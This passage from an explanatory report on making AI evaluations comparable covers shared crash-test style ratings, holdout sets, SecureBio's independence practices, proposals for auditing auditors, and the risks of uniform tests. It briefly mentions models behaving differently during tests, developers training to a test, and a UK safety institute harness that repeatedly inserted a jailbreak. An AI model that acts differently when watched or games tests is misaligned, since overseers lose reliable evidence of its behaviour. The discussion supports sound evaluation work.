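Catteddu argues for using several scanners because no single evaluator can anticipate every failure or attack. Perfect agreement therefore isn't the goal, since some of the scanners' value comes from finding different problems. The Alliance could keep that benefit by publishing each scanner's score alongside the combined one.

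### Could AI have crash tests?

A more ambitious idea is a central body like Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers cooperate voluntarily because good ratings help them sell cars. An AI equivalent might receive a nearly final version of each model a week before release and run the same tests on all of them. It could run each test with both a standard harness and the developer's preferred one, and publish both scores.

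If evaluators all ran the same tasks, many needless differences between their results would disappear. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, but OpenAI has reported results on 477 of them while Anthropic has reported results on all 500. A model that solves 334 of the 477 scores 70%. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it does on the other 23 tasks. That difference could easily change the order of closely matched models.

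However, cars are easier to rate than AI models. A crash barrier works the same way on every car, whereas attackers adapt to the model they target. A developer can also change a model's filters overnight, so that the rating describes a version nobody uses. Crash testers can check their ratings against injuries in real accidents, but there is no such record for the worst AI harms. Both cars and AI models can behave differently during tests. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they ran.

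A central body would also need to keep its questions secret. NIST (2026) describes a new programme, AITE, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on hidden data and NIST supplies common metrics and scoring. NIST says the first three tasks involve image analysis, so the programme does not yet produce risk ratings, but it is a precedent for how a central body could run tests.

### Who checks the evaluators?

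Even a perfect shared test is only as reliable as the people who run it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets out conditions for independent assessment. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped to develop the standard and explains how it applies each part:

| Subject | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access | Requests versions without safety filters or safety training, and states publicly if its access was inadequate |
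| Conflicts of interest | Discloses funding and never accepts payment that depends on the results |
| Independence | Chooses its own methods and controls its own public reports |
| Transparency | Reports the tests, tools, settings and model versions it used |
| Sensitive information | Removes dangerous or confidential details, and states whether this affects its conclusions |

Developers can see a report before publication and identify confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. If two evaluators' results differ, a reader who trusts these rules can largely rule out developer influence as the reason. The results could still differ because each evaluator chooses its own tests.

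SecureBio also publishes corrections when it finds errors or changes its opinion. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't tell which tasks to train for. It also keeps some tasks entirely private as a *holdout set*. If a model does much better on the other tasks than on the holdout set, it may have encountered some of those other tasks in training.

Suppose a model solves 80% of 200 ordinary tasks and 60% of 50 holdout tasks. If the two sets are equally hard, luck alone would rarely produce a gap this large. With only ten holdout tasks, the same gap could easily be luck, so a holdout set has to be fairly large to be useful.

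These are SecureBio's own statements about its conduct, so someone else would have to confirm that it follows them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

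They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's own statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

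An assurance level rates the audit, not the company's safety. Suppose an AAL-1 audit finds no serious faults at one company, and an AAL-2 audit finds two at another. The second company may be less safe, or its auditors may have looked harder. Publishing the level with the findings would help readers avoid a hasty comparison.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when important assumptions behind them stop being true, for example because the developer has changed the model. This would improve on ratings that stay online without a warning long after the system has changed.

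The proposal would make audits more trustworthy and give reports a standard structure, but results still wouldn't be fully comparable because auditors would choose many of their own methods. Several of the people behind it work for organisations that test or rate AI, including METR and SaferAI. Their experience is a good reason to take the proposal seriously, but they also have a stake in it, since more auditing could mean more work for their employers. They acknowledge a similar problem with auditors who depend on payments from the companies they audit, and call for urgent work on alternatives.

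### What the EU Code requires

As NAAIMES notes, the EU's Code of Practice already requires its signatories' model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must support the conclusion the evaluator draws from it, the result must hold outside the test, and others must be able to get the same result.

These requirements don't create a common scale. Signatories define and justify their own risk tiers, so two developers could produce sound, reproducible evidence about equally capable models and still put the models in different tiers. A regulator could compare the developers' reasons for choosing those tiers, but couldn't rely on the tier labels to compare the models' risks.

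### The case against uniform tests

If evaluators share a test, developers may train their models to pass it. Suppose a developer trains on questions much like those in a popular test and raises its model's score from 60% to 85%, without making the model any better at other tasks. Every evaluator who uses that test would report about 85%, and their agreement would look like strong evidence. The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Keeping the questions secret helps, but a developer that has seen some of them can generate more of the same kind.

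A single method can also give every evaluator the same blind spot. If three evaluators use independent methods, each with a 30% chance of missing a certain dangerous behaviour, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they share a method and its flaws, the chance could be as high as 30%. In practice, the chance usually falls between these two figures, because evaluators read the same research and often use similar AI models as judges.

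A standard harness can also miss some risks. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts built a harness that inserted a jailbreak repeatedly during the conversation. A fixed list of single prompts would have missed that attack. OpenAI found that condensing the history, one of the features that helped on ARC-AGI-3, improved GPT-5.5's results on long hacking exercises.

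Evaluators can also choose too narrow a set of things to test. NAAIMES warns that automated scoring encourages them to measure what a machine can easily mark. A shared automated test could spread that bias to everyone who adopts it. For example, a hospital may care most about whether a model recognises when a patient needs urgent help, which is harder to mark than a multiple-choice question.

NIST is also drafting a framework to help organisations build evaluations for their own purposes instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital and a bank that use it might learn more about their own risks, but they would have less reason to expect their scores to be comparable.

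Most of these objections apply much more to uniform tests than to uniform reporting. Requiring evaluators to disclose their token budget, for example, doesn't give developers a test to train their models for. Evaluators could therefore agree on detailed minimum reporting requirements and share only a small core of tests. Each evaluator would run these on several of the same models before using its own methods. The shared tests would show how much the evaluators' setups affect the results, and their other tests could still find what the shared ones miss.

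The core would need regular replacement as developers learned to train for it, and evaluators would have to run each new version on older models to keep the results comparable, as METR did when it expanded the tasks for its time horizons. Such reruns are expensive, which is a good reason to keep the core small. IBM Research reports an estimate of up to $370,000 to reproduce the results in Every Eval Ever's database, not counting tests of agents, reasoning models or repeated runs, which need far more computing power.
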